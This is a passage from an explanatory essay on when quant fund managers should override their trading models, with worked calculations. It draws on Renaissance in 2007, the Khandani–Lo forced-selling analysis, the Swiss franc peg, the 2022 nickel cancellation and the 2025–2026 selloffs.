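In 1990 Medallion gained 55.9% after fees. "I didn't think they would be as good as they were," Berlekamp later said of the models, as quoted in Fin24. Simons told him that the fund could make 80% the next year, according to an extract from Zuckerman's *Market Renaissance*. Berlekamp tired of the constant phone calls and went back to teaching. He sold his shares to Simons for six times what he had paid 16 months earlier, according to the IEEE Information Theory Society.

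The 1990 result is evidence about the new system, so it doesn't settle whether Simons or Ax was right about the old one. The old system might have recovered as Ax expected and still earned less than its replacement. To find out, someone would have had to keep running it in simulation through 1990, and Renaissance has published no such record. Luck also contributed to the 1990 result, since the fund owned oil futures when Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. The known cases are also biased toward success. Medallion's rebuild is famous because the fund went on to make a fortune, while funds that stopped, rebuilt and failed have left few accounts.

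The poor record of the longer-term trades is better evidence for Simons, because it points to a particular part of the system. That evidence would be stronger if the team had predicted which part was failing before looking at the results. But Simons could justify a pause without proving that the model was broken. If Ax was right, stopping cost the fund some months of profit, whereas continuing to trade with a broken model after a 30% loss could have ruined the fund.

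The move to faster trading also made any later dispute of this kind easier to settle. Medallion's Sharpe ratio in the 1990s was 1.89, according to Lux. At that level, the 6.2/S² rule gives a wait of under two years.

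## Cutting, holding or adding during sudden losses

When a fund loses a tenth of its capital in a day, people have hours to decide whether to cut, hold or add to its positions, so they can't rely on tests that need years of returns. The best-documented decisions of this kind date from August 2007, when many quant funds lost heavily in the same week. Renaissance had been through something similar seven years earlier.

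### Renaissance in March 2000

In early 2000, when Renaissance was doing extremely well, its head of risk was worried about the firm's internet shares. Peter Brown trusted the computer and dismissed the concern. The firm then had big losses on three consecutive days. Brown told Goldman Sachs that he worked through both nights trying to understand what was happening, and had gone about 50 hours without sleep by the time of the third loss.

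Brown didn't disclose how much the firm lost or whether it cut the positions. Medallion didn't lose money over the full quarter, since Teitelbaum reported in late 2007 that its last negative quarter was in early 1999. The positions may have recovered, or the fund may have earned enough in January and February to absorb the losses, so the quarterly result doesn't show that trusting the computer was right.

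Brown apologised to Simons for misjudging the risk, which is a different mistake from forecasting badly. Suppose a fund owns $1 million of each of 100 internet shares, each with an annual volatility of 60%. If the shares move independently, the holding swings by about $6 million in a typical year. If their correlation is 0.5, it swings by about $43 million. A model that assumed independence could pick good shares and still hold far too much of them. Brown didn't say Renaissance had made this error, but the risk head had asked about the size of the positions, and Brown's answer didn't address it.

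### How forced selling spread in August 2007

Quant funds guard their models closely, yet many of them lost money on the same days in the second week of August 2007. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to any fund's trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they looked for the cause by simulating a simple strategy. It buys shares that lagged the market the day before and shorts those that beat it. Shorting means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

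weight of a share today = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the strategy buys a share that fell 1% and sells short one that rose 4%, betting 50% more on the second. Its purchases and short sales are equal in value, so a general rise or fall in share prices should hardly affect it, which makes it "market-neutral". It makes money when yesterday's moves reverse and loses money when they continue, as they do when a big seller spends several days selling the same shares. Losses in this strategy are therefore a sign of forced selling.

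| Date in August 2007 | Return without leverage | Return with leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

At leverage of 8, the fund buys $4 of shares and sells $4 short for every $1 of capital, which multiplies its returns by four. Khandani and Lo chose that figure because the strategy had become less profitable. By 2006 it needed leverage of almost 8 to earn what it had earned in 1998 with leverage of 2, and they thought real funds had borrowed more for the same reason.

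Measured against the strategy's 2006 volatility, the loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations. But the US stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, and over the whole week the strategy lost only 1.7% even with leverage. Khandani and Lo concluded that somebody had been selling out of need and proposed the following chain of events:

1. A large fund or bank trading desk, perhaps short of cash after losses on mortgage-related debt, quickly closed a portfolio of shares, which were easier to sell than the debt.
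2. Its trades pushed down the shares it had owned and pushed up those it had sold short.
3. Other quant funds had similar positions because they had studied the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software. They lost money even though nothing had happened to the companies.
4. Those funds cut their positions too, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits, and caused further losses on Thursday.
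5. The selling ran out, or new buyers noticed the strange prices, and on Friday much of the move reversed.

Khandani and Lo call the fourth step "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Leverage explains why it did so much damage. A fund with $25 million of capital, $100 million of shares and $100 million of short sales has leverage of 8. If it loses $2 million, its remaining $23 million supports only $184 million of positions at the same leverage, so it closes $16 million. Each dollar of losses leads to eight dollars of trading. Suppose that closing one dollar of positions costs the funds that share them m dollars in total. The first dollar lost then causes another 8m dollars of losses, those cause 64m², and so on:

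total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − 8m)

If m is 5 cents, the funds together lose 1.7 times the initial loss. If it is 10 cents, they lose five times as much, and at 12.5 cents the selling doesn't stop on its own. With leverage of 4, the multiple at 10 cents would be only 1.7. Real funds don't all restore their leverage after every loss, but the calculation shows how a shock that would be small for any one fund alone can ruin the whole group.

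Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, report on a real portfolio whose daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.23% from January 2005 to 7 August 2007. It lost 4% on 8 August and another 4% on 9 August. They argue that if every quant fund makes a modest cut of 10% at the same time, "every quant is crushed". Running several kinds of strategy didn't help much. The portfolio's correlation with a simple short-term strategy rose from 0.18 between January and July to 0.84 in August.

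Khandani and Lo stress that their explanation is tentative and rests on indirect evidence. Their simulation also ignores trading costs. In their 2011 follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, they used trade-by-trade data to identify two bursts of selling, on 1 and 6 August. They also found that traders who normally buy when others need to sell suddenly withdrew from 8 August, and that the wider episode began in July and continued past the 10 August rebound until the end of the year.

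### The argument inside Renaissance

Brown was flying home from holiday when the losses hit. Simons's assistant told him to come back as soon as he could, and he took a taxi from Newark airport to Long Island. There he found Simons, Robert Mercer and Paul Broder, the head of risk control, watching the screens.

Brown told Goldman Sachs that Simons was "really scared" and wanted to cut hard. Broder also wanted to cut, which Brown said risk heads always do because their job is to prevent losses. Mercer was calm and didn't object to cutting. The model was making larger predictions than Brown had ever seen, and he concluded that other funds were dumping similar positions and driving prices to ridiculous levels. He wanted to hold or even add. He lost the argument but persuaded the others to cut more slowly, and the market then rebounded sharply.

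The risk cut went against the model's output, which favored bigger bets. Brown had trusted the computer in 2000 without looking closely, but by 2007 he had at least examined the data and had an explanation for the losses. He may still have argued for a more extreme course than he would have taken alone. He later asked Simons whether he worried about leaving such an aggressive person in charge. Simons replied that Brown had been aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk.

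Gregory Zuckerman's book supports Brown's account that the firm cut its positions. According to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), Simons decided to sell more of the firm's share positions until the market stabilised, and met with scepticism. When the funds recovered, some staff complained that the gains would have been larger if he hadn't overridden the trading system. Simons answered, "I'd make the same decision again." The book describes him as scared at a meeting on 6 August, a day when Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy still made money. Renaissance may have started losing money before the strategy did, which would fit the burst of selling on 1 August.

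Bloomberg's 2016 account, which Fin24 republished, differs on whether Renaissance cut its positions. It says the executives were preparing to sell and were "on the verge of capitulating" when the market rebounded, and that the lesson they learned was "Don't mess with the models." Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen people, but Renaissance's executives declined to comment. It's more likely that Renaissance did cut, because Brown was in the room and he and Zuckerman both describe cuts. Brown drew a different lesson, to keep enough in reserve "to just hang on".

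The size of Medallion's loss is also uncertain. Bloomberg's insiders said the fund lost almost $1 billion, or about a fifth of its value, in a matter of days. Nocera (2007), in the New York Times column *markets quake and neutral strategy*, put the loss at 8.7%. But the Wall Street Journal's *How Market Turmoil* gave the same figure for the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, the firm's much larger fund for clients, so Nocera probably had the wrong fund.

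Medallion finished August up 3.9%, according to Teitelbaum. If it was down 20% for the month at its worst, it must have gained about 30% from that low by the end of the month. It ended the year up 85.9%, according to Bloomberg. The firm had reduced its positions before those gains, so the staff who complained were probably right that holding would have earned more. Nobody has published how much more, because that would require knowing the size and timing of the cuts.

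### AQR, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and D. E. Shaw

AQR cut its positions a little and then bought. Its flagship hedge fund was down 13% for August by the morning of 10 August. Cliff Asness told Nocera that "if we stuck to the theory, we'd be dead", because in theory such losses were impossible. Once he and his partners realised the scale of the selling, they began what Nocera called a mild deleveraging, and AQR eventually started buying cheap shares again. By 18 August the fund had regained half the loss. In a letter to clients, quoted in The Washington Post's *For Wall Street's Math Brains, Miscalculations*, Asness wrote that "this isn't about models", but about a strategy that had become too crowded. Ten years later, AQR's *The August of our Discontent* (2017) reported that quantitative share strategies had recovered almost fully within a few weeks.

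Goldman Sachs announced that it had raised $3 billion in new capital for one of its funds. On 13 August it revealed that its two main quant funds, Global Alpha and Global Equity Opportunities, had lost 27% and 30% since the start of the year, according to de Sa'Pinto (2007). More than half of Global Alpha's loss came in the first ten days of August. The bank's reasoning resembled Brown's. In a report at the time, quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), it blamed the price moves on deleveraging and a shortage of buyers rather than on news about the companies, and argued that prices no longer reflected the companies' value.

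Goldman's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would almost certainly not occur in the history of the universe. The bank had measured the standard deviation in calmer times, when fewer funds were trying to sell the same shares.

Morgan Stanley's quant trading desk offers the clearest evidence that cutting positions reduced gains in the recovery. The desk lost $390 million in one day in August, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Traders Lost $390 Million in One Day* (2007), and about $480 million over the quarter. Morgan Stanley told investors that its losses peaked in early August and that later gains reduced them, "albeit at much reduced positions". Euromoney's *Morgan Stanley takes hedge fund hit* also reported that managers had already cut their positions when the strategies began to recover,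 so they gained less from the recovery. The bank didn't say whether people, automatic limits or the models triggered the cuts.

What D. E. Shaw did that week doesn't appear to be public. Nocera named David Shaw alongside Simons and Asness as a leader of the field, but did not report what Shaw's firm did.

*Need for liquidity throws spanner in quant models* (Brewster, 2007) reported that several funds at First Quadrant, a quant manager, were still up for the year. The firm's investment chief credited a more "tactical and opportunistic" approach than most quants used, though he admitted that the waves of selling had hurt his firm too. Year-to-date returns don't show how well that approach worked in August.

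### What each choice would have earned

Khandani and Lo's returns allow a direct comparison of the choices. A hypothetical fund has $100 million of capital at the close on Monday 6 August and runs their strategy with leverage of 8, so it holds $400 million of shares and $400 million of short sales. It loses $4.6 million on Tuesday and $11.3 million on Wednesday, leaving $84.0 million. On Wednesday evening, its managers decide what to do. The last column shows the outcome if the losses of Thursday 9 August had repeated on Friday.

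| Decision on Wednesday evening | Positions | Capital on Thursday | Capital on Friday | Friday, if the losses had repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a quarter | $1,000m | $69.7m | $99.3m | $55.4m |
| Hold | $800m | $72.6m | $96.3m | $61.2m |
| Halve | $400m | $78.3m | $90.2m | $72.6m |
| Close everything | $0 | $84.0m | $84.0m | $84.0m |

Adding gave the best result, and closing cost $12.3 million compared with holding, but nobody knew on Wednesday that the rebound would come on Friday. If the only two possibilities were the actual returns and a repeat of Thursday's loss on Friday, holding on Wednesday had a better expected result than closing only if the chance of the rebound was above 65%. By Thursday evening, the first loss had already happened, so the chance only had to be above 33%.

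A slow cut, like the one Brown obtained, falls in between. If the fund had halved its positions in five equal steps, starting on Wednesday evening, it would have had $92.7 million on Friday. Cutting slowly also reduces the fund's own effect on prices. These figures leave out trading costs, so they make cutting look better than it was. If closing positions in a panicked market costs 0.5% of their value, halving the positions costs another $2 million.

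"Holding" can also mean either keeping the same positions or continuing to follow the model. The fund in the table keeps its positions at $800 million while its capital shrinks, so its leverage rises from 8 to 11. Many models size positions in proportion to capital, as the formula for the gold trade did. If the fund's model resets leverage to 8 every evening, the fund sells after each loss and finishes with $92.6 million. Keeping $800 million of positions would then mean overriding the model.

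### When lenders decide

The table also assumes that the fund's brokers let it keep the positions. Suppose instead that they set a maximum leverage:

- **A limit of 12:** Leverage never gets that high, so the fund can hold and finishes with $96.3 million.
- **A limit of 10:** On Thursday evening its capital supports only $726 million of positions. It has to close $74 million at the worst prices of the week and finishes with $94.1 million.
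- **A limit of 8:** The fund starts at the limit, so holding is impossible from the first loss. It sells every evening and finishes with $92.6 million.
- **A limit of 8, which the brokers lower to 4 on Thursday evening:** The fund has $74.9 million left and may keep only $300 million of positions. It finishes with $83.8 million.

In the last case, managers who kept as much as they were allowed were right to expect a rebound, but they had too little left to profit from it and finished with slightly less than managers who closed everything on Wednesday. Khandani and Lo write that holding through the week took "fortitude (and the credit lines)", so courage alone was not enough. In this fund, adding a quarter on Wednesday would have required a limit of at least 12 that evening and more than 14 on Thursday.

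### Being right and staying solvent

Brown's enormous predictions were weaker evidence than they sound, because a model that bets on prices returning to normal makes its biggest predictions both when it has its best opportunities and when it is most wrong. Suppose a model values a share at $40 and the price is $38, so it forecasts a gain of about 5%. If forced selling drives the price to $34, the forecast rises to about 18%. The forecast would rise just as much if the price fell to $34 because the company had really lost value and the model had missed it.

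Evidence from outside the forecasts supported Brown. Many unrelated shares moved sharply without news, the broad market was fairly steady at first, and similar funds were losing on the same days. That made forced selling the most likely cause. But the evidence didn't show how much was left to sell, so a fund could know the cause of its losses and still run out of capital before the selling stopped.

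Simons faced that uncertainty and, as in 1989, preferred missing some profit to risking the fund. The decision probably cost money, but his willingness to make it again is reasonable. That willingness doesn't prove he was right, because the danger he feared never materialised.

Following Brown's lesson about reserves would have made the argument less urgent. To keep $800 million of positions under a leverage limit of 8, the fund must still have $100 million of capital on Thursday evening. Since the positions lose $27.4 million in three days, it has to start with $127.4 million, which puts its starting leverage at about 6.3. It can then hold through the week and lose 2.9%, instead of the 7.4% it loses if it has to sell every evening.

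In ordinary times, the reserve lowers the fund's return above cash by about a fifth, because the same profit is spread over more capital. If the fund would otherwise earn 20% above cash, the reserve costs about 4.3 percentage points a year and saves 4.5 in a week like this one. Such weeks don't come every year, so the reserve loses money on average unless it prevents something worse. Its main value is in helping the fund survive, for example by preventing lenders from closing its positions for good.

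Renaissance seems to have acted on the lesson quickly. Brown said that by October 2008 it had more in reserve and felt secure in its own positions, but now worried about the firms it traded with.

### The falls of October and November 2026

The market falls of late 2026 tested reserves harder because they lasted longer. In late October, hedge funds had their steepest daily losses since the Covid period, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reported that they then lost more than 3% in the week ending 20 November, their worst week since April 2025. A fund that used up its reserve to hold its positions in October would have had none left for November.

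Crowding again contributed to losses that hit many funds at once. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) attributes them to crowded technology positions, along with geopolitical shocks and turbulent credit markets. Quant funds in China lost all their 2026 gains, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026).

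Much of the selling by systematic funds followed from their rules. Volatility-control funds, which hold fewer shares when prices swing more, had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, published on 25 November. Their rule halves a position when volatility doubles, as the sizing formula for the gold trade does. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index moved 3% to 6% on some days. If 3% were a typical daily move, yearly volatility would be about 48%.

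Trend-following funds were already betting on falls in the main US share indexes. Goldman Sachs's trading desk estimated that the funds' models would generate orders to sell another $68 billion of shares worldwide over the next five trading days. The estimate doesn't show what the funds actually traded, and share prices had recently started to recover.

No systematic fund appears to have disclosed a human override during these falls. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reported widespread leverage cuts after losses in both systematic strategies and stock-picking strategies run by people. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* described an even sharper reduction among share-trading funds in the first week of November. Neither set of data separates human decisions from model orders, so neither is evidence that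 quants overrode their systems.

"Don't mess with the models" would have required opposite actions in the two crises. In August 2007, Renaissance's model called for larger positions, and people cut them. In 2026, volatility-control and trend-following models generated the selling, and a manager who wanted to hold would have had to override them. These models will also buy back automatically when volatility falls or prices establish an upward trend, whereas people who cut risk have to decide when to end the cut. But when prices swing sharply in both directions, a fund following the models can sell after each fall and buy back after each recovery. Morgan Stanley's desk in effect did this in 2007, when it met the rebound with much smaller positions.

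A volatility-control fund with plenty of spare cash still sells when volatility doubles, because its formula ignores whether the fund has enough cash to wait. Brown's lesson applies to funds whose models call for holding or adding to positions but whose lenders might stop them. The public figures for 2026 don't show how much spare capital such funds had, or whether those with more lost less.

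## Acting on events the model cannot see

In August 2007, Renaissance's executives had the same price data as their model and argued about what it meant. The case for an override is usually stronger when people know a decisive fact that the model has no input for. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula based on a professor's habits predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. In a broken-leg case, the fact is almost certain, its effect is obvious, and it is too rare to appear in the formula's data.

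In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that people who are free to overrule a formula find too many "broken leg" exceptions, and introduce more errors than they correct. For example, an observer might overrule the formula because the professor has a cold, but a professor with a cold will probably still go to the cinema.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres wrote that "discretionary escape hatches have costs too", in a passage quoted by the investing blog Greenbackd. His example is the Mercury spacecraft, whose astronauts demanded a hatch they could open from inside. In 1961 Gus Grissom's capsule sank after its hatch blew too early. Ayres blames Grissom for panicking, though Grissom denied panicking and NASA never showed that he did. Ayres advises keeping discretion for decisions that people make better than machines.

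### How sure a person has to be

Suppose an override saves an amount L if the model is wrong and costs G if the model is right. If p is the chance that the model is wrong, the override pays on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + L)

For example, a fund owns $10 million of a carmaker's shares, and its model forecasts a 2% gain. Regulators accuse the company of cheating on emissions tests, and an analyst fears the shares will fall another 15%. Selling them and buying them back later costs $20,000.

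- If the analyst is right, selling avoids a loss of $1.5 million, so L is $1.48 million after costs.
- If the model is right, selling gives up $200,000 of profit, so G is $220,000 with costs.
- The break-even chance is 220,000 ÷ (220,000 + 1,480,000) = 13%.

The fund should sell if it thinks the analyst has more than a 13% chance of being right. Selling only half the shares halves both L and G. The break-even chance stays the same, but a mistake costs half as much.

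A threshold this low is easy to abuse because the analyst estimates both L and p. If the shares would fall only another 3%, the threshold rises to 44%. Overestimating p does as much harm. Suppose the analyst sees 20 such cases and puts the chance at 30% each time. The overrides earn $5.8 million in total if six cases turn out to be real, but lose $1 million if only two do.

Markets also differ from Meehl's cinema example because a share price falls as soon as other investors read the news, whereas his formula receives no information about the broken leg. L includes only the losses still to come. If D. E. Shaw owned Volkswagen shares when the emissions scandal broke in 2015, cutting the position helped only if the price kept falling after the firm sold. People are more likely to help when the fact concerns whether the fund can trade at all or whether it will get its money back.

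### Renaissance's margin money in 2008

A fund leaves margin with its brokers, and if a broker goes bankrupt, the fund may lose some of that money or wait years for it. A model that forecasts prices would not normally account for this risk.

Peter Brown told Goldman Sachs that in the autumn of 2008, Renaissance's staff spent a lot of time with the firms it traded with and watched the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company defaults on its debts. Two senior executives from one of those firms came to Renaissance's New York office and assured him that Renaissance's margin money was safe. Brown was inclined to believe them, but Simons said, "They wouldn't have requested the meeting unless they were in real trouble." Renaissance took its money out, and the firm "just disappeared" shortly afterwards.

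The break-even rule suggests that Simons didn't need to be very sure the broker would fail. Suppose a fund has $500 million at a broker, would lose half of it in a bankruptcy, and can move it for $1 million. Moving the money is worthwhile if the chance of bankruptcy exceeds 0.4%. If insurance against the broker's default costs 5% a year, and creditors would lose 60% of what they are owed, the implied chance of default is about 8% a year, or 0.7% a month, which is already enough to justify leaving. If firms in serious trouble are five times as likely as sound ones to send executives on such a visit, the visit raises the chance from 0.7% to 3.4%.

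Brown didn't name the firm or give the amount, and he was speaking 15 years later. It is also unclear what Renaissance saved, because a failing firm can be taken over without its clients losing money. Bear Stearns's clients kept their money when JPMorgan bought the bank in 2008, while hedge funds with assets at Lehman Brothers' London arm waited years to get theirs back. Clients who withdraw on suspicion also help bring down a weak firm, although each has good reason to leave.

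Moving margin is an override only if the fund has to close positions to leave its broker. If another broker takes over the positions, the fund still holds exactly what its model calls for. No comparable decision by Man AHL or D. E. Shaw in 2008 appears to be public.

### The Swiss franc before January 2015

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank stopped the franc's rise by promising to buy unlimited foreign currency whenever a euro fell to 1.20 francs. *Long Swiss franc players hit by SNB move* reported at the time that the announcement hurt hedge funds and trading advisers that had bet on a stronger franc. The cap held until 15 January 2015, when the bank dropped it without warning. The franc rose by as much as 41% against the euro that day, according to Bloomberg's *Asia Top-Gaining Macro Fund Offset Franc Loss With Bonds, Stocks*.

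A cap like this is dangerous for a fund that sizes its positions by volatility. Suppose a $100 million fund has a forecast of 0.8 that the franc will fall against the euro and the same 2% risk budget as for its gold trade.

| Estimated yearly volatility | Position | Loss if the franc jumps 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (an ordinary currency) | $20 million | $3 million |
| 1.6% (held steady by a central bank) | $100 million | $15 million |

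The formula assigns a low risk because of the calm, but the calm depends on a promise that the central bank can withdraw with a single statement.

Several large quantitative managers had stopped trading the franc when the bank first intervened, according to ForexLive (2015), which summarised a Financial Times report. They said their computers could no longer use past prices to predict how the currency would move. One of them, Leda Braga, who headed the $8 billion firm Systematica, said, "In that situation you cannot base your analysis on historical data." Braga only had to recognise that her models were based on market conditions that no longer held, without predicting when the cap would end or which way the franc would then move. Capital Hedge, a smaller firm, was also out of the franc on the day the cap ended, according to Top Traders Unplugged's *Trade Innovation for the Future*, though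 perhaps for a different reason. None of these managers described continuing to trade the franc with a limit on position size.

Other funds were still trading the Swiss franc in January 2015. The Campbell Fund Trust, which combines trend-following with other models, lost money that month on bets against the franc, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. It made more than it lost there from bets against the euro and the Canadian dollar. Jerry Parker said in Top Traders Unplugged's *Trend Following Offers Diversification Risk Mitigation* that his firm, Chesapeake Capital, made money on one of its two franc positions and lost money on the other.

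For funds on the wrong side, planned exits failed because the price jumped past them. RCM Alternatives, a futures broker, reported the same day in *The Swiss (Franc) isn't all that Neutral* that managers had exited at losses two to three times as large as their risk models prescribed. In the same article, Covenant Capital, a trend-following manager, explained why slower traders lost less. A long-term trader who had planned to exit after a move of 600 points lost 1,800, three times the intended amount. A short-term trader who had planned to risk 40 points, and so could hold a much larger position, lost 45 times the intended amount.

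Covenant thought that nearly every trend follower had lost heavily on the franc. Opalesque reported that Lyxor, which tracked $288 billion of hedge fund assets, expected trend followers to gain from the franc's rise. Both could be partly right, because the result depended on which currency a fund had traded against the franc. A fund that held francs against euros would have gained from the jump. But the cap had tied the franc to a falling euro, so the franc had been falling against the dollar too, and a trend follower would naturally have bet on a further fall. A manager who excluded only the euro-franc rate could therefore still have lost money on the dollar-franc rate.

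Man AHL seems to have kept trading the franc. Its AHL Currency fund gained 4% from the start of the year to 16 January, partly because of the franc's volatility, according to IBTimes' *Man Group shares soar as hedge fund giant makes a mint*. This is weak evidence, since the franc's jump also moved other currencies. Man AHL Diversified I LP's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2016) attributes that fund's January currency gains to betting on the dollar against the euro and the pound, and doesn't mention the franc or an override. There appears to be no public account of how D. E. Shaw and Renaissance handled the franc.

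A fund's overall return doesn't show whether it held francs. Systematica's BlueTrend fund gained about 3% that week without trading the currency, according to Bloomberg's *Braga's Systematica Gains 7% This Month Amid Swiss Franc Turmoil*. ISAM, another systematic firm, made 7% on the day of the jump, according to FA Magazine's *Quants Win Back Investors As Swiss Franc Fuels Volatility Gains* (2015), but bonds and other currencies also moved sharply in those weeks.

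The exclusion probably saved a diversified fund less than the size of the jump suggests. RCM Alternatives, which earns money from clients who invest with such managers, put the worst losses for most systematic funds at 3% to 5%. Braga's reasoning is still sound, because a fund that can't estimate a position's risk has no basis for deciding how large the position should be.

### Russian shares and London nickel in 2022

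A fund that had bet against the Swiss franc could still buy it back on 15 January 2015, though at a terrible price. In 2022, two exchanges prevented funds from closing their positions.

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February, and Moscow's main share index lost about a third of its value that day. The exchange opened on Friday and stayed closed on Monday. When it partly reopened on 24 March, foreigners still couldn't sell. By then MSCI had removed Russian shares from its indexes, which many funds follow, at a price of effectively zero.

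Suppose a fund owned $10 million of Russian shares in mid-February 2022, when American officials were warning publicly of an invasion. Assume the fund expected to make $300,000 by holding the shares if the market stayed open, and would lose the whole $10 million if it closed. Selling was then the better choice if the chance of a closure was above 2.9%. A manager who put that chance at 5% should have sold, even while expecting the shares to rise. A short position offered no protection, because a fund that couldn't buy the shares back couldn't collect its profit, even if its model had correctly predicted a fall.

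The nearest documented precedent is from 2014, when D. E. Shaw quickly reduced its Moscow exposure after the annexation of Crimea. In 2022, the same response would have worked only if the firm had finished by Friday evening. No public account shows D. E. Shaw or Man AHL overriding a model in Russian assets that year. Many investors also stopped trading because sanctions required it, which does not count as discretion.

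Nickel on the London Metal Exchange rose from under $30,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March 2022 to about $48,000 at Monday's close, then passed $100,000 early on Tuesday. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. English courts later upheld the decision.

A trend-following fund that sold 200 tonnes on Tuesday morning at $80,000 a tonne would have made the sale for $16 million. The cancellation would have returned the nickel to the fund, at a value of $9.6 million. Trading resumed on 16 March, and the price fell by the daily limit several times. By 21 March it was about $31,000 a tonne, and the fund's nickel would have been worth $6.2 million. A fund that had bought nickel in London and sold it in Shanghai would have had only the London half of its trade cancelled.

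The exchange cancelled Tuesday's orders, whether a person or a model had placed them. Monday's sales stood, and a volatility-based model that updated during the day would probably have made some, since the price had risen by two thirds. A human override could have improved on that only if someone had acted on Monday because they feared what the exchange might do. No such override by Man AHL or D. E. Shaw is documented.

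### March 2020 and the tariffs of April 2025

The pandemic was a better candidate for a broken-leg case than most market falls, because newspapers were covering the epidemic in January 2020 and few models had an input for one. But a person who sold shares on that news also had to decide when to buy them back. On 23 March the US Federal Reserve promised to buy government bonds without limit. Shares reached their low that day and rose by 9% the next.

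Funds could at least keep trading. "Liquidity did get stretched, but we were able to trade everything," Razvan Remsing of Aspect Capital told HedgeNordic (2020). Even for US government bonds, the gap between buying and selling prices widened to eight times its normal size. If the normal gap is 0.015%, the wider gap is 0.12%, or $12,000 on a $10 million position. A manager can afford that cost to wait a day for better information, but in Moscow, waiting from Friday to Monday could have cost the entire position.

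When Goldman Sachs asked Brown how Renaissance had responded to Covid, he did not mention an override. No override is documented at Man AHL or D. E. Shaw for March 2020 either.

President Trump's tariff announcement of 2 April 2025 had a published date, so a fund could have decided in advance whether to hold its usual positions that evening. The tariffs were larger than investors expected. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell 10.5% over the next two days, then rose 9.5% on 9 April alone when Trump paused most of them for 90 days. The outcome for a fund with $100 million in the index on 2 April depended on when it acted:

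| Decision | Value on 9 April |
|---|---|
| Sell everything before the announcement | $100.0 million |
| Hold | $96.2 million |
| Sell everything at the close on 4 April | $89.5 million |

On the evening of 4 April, people had no broken-leg fact to act on, because the tariffs were already public and nobody outside the White House knew what Trump would do next. If the only possibilities were another 10% fall or a 10% rise, the break-even chance of a fall was 50%. A manager would therefore have needed to forecast politics better than chance, which few people who build trading models claim they can do.

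Trend followers did badly in the first half of 2025. Aspect Capital's *Living With Trend Following* (2026) considers whether the tariff shock was "simply too complex to navigate". It draws on 25 years of history, including the dotcom crash and the global financial crisis, when events looked just as confusing at the time. Aspect sells trend-following funds, so it has a reason to be reassuring. This history also isn't enough to tell whether overrides would have helped in April 2025, which would require comparing their results with what the models earned. No override by Renaissance, Man AHL or D. E. Shaw in that episode appears to be public.

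### Turning overrides into written rules

A firm that makes the same override several times can turn it into a rule. Braga's decision about the franc, for example, might become a standing instruction not to trade any currency while its central bank publicly limits the price. Once the firm has researched and approved the rule, it is a model change rather than an override, and the computer drops such currencies from its list without anyone having to argue about each one.

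Other events can be handled in a similar way, and a firm might adopt rules like these:

| Event | What triggers the rule | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak counterparty | The price of insurance against its default passes a set level | Moves spare margin to another broker within a day |
| Currency peg | The central bank announces a limit | Removes every pair that includes the currency |
| Exchange that may close | Threat of war, sanctions or controls on moving money abroad | Caps the position at an amount the fund can afford to lose entirely |
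| Scheduled policy announcement | A date in the calendar | Cuts positions the evening before, if tests on past announcements support it |

The peg rule still has to specify whether it covers currencies that a central bank manages without announcing a limit, and when the fund can trade an excluded currency again. The franc's jump alone would have pushed a volatility estimate based on 60 days of prices above 30% a year, and the sizing formula would have kept positions very small until that day dropped out of the estimate. The signals would have continued to use prices from the capped years for longer, so a cautious rule would exclude the currency until those prices had left the model's data too.

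A milder rule sets a minimum volatility estimate. With an 8% floor, the $100 million franc position shrinks to $20 million, and the fund can keep trading the currency. The floor doesn't require anyone to notice the peg, so it also covers markets that are quiet for reasons nobody has identified.

A manager can have a standing exclusion and still make very strict public promises about discretion. Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. told investors in its reports for 2013 and 2015 that its manager never engaged in discretionary trading. A manager could drop the franc from its list of markets and keep that promise, because the computer would still choose every trade in the remaining markets. Transtrend is more open about choosing its markets by hand, which de Boer says it does "based on our view on these markets". Braga's comments don't make clear whether Systematica wrote a general rule or made a decision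 about one currency.

Some decisions are hard to turn into rules. Simons inferred trouble when two executives asked for a meeting, but a fund that dropped every broker whose executives visited would soon run out of brokers. Firms can also write too many rules. A firm that adds an exclusion after every bad surprise repeats the mistake Meehl described, and because the exclusions are permanent, each false broken leg keeps costing it money. A proposed rule therefore needs the same kind of test as a new signal. Researchers can test a rule about currency pegs on many past cases, including the pound's exit from Europe's exchange-rate system in 1992, the Thai baht in 1997 and the Argentine peso in 2002, whereas a rule against trading London nickel would be based almost entirely on the events of one Tuesday morning.

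## Keeping or changing the model in a long losing period

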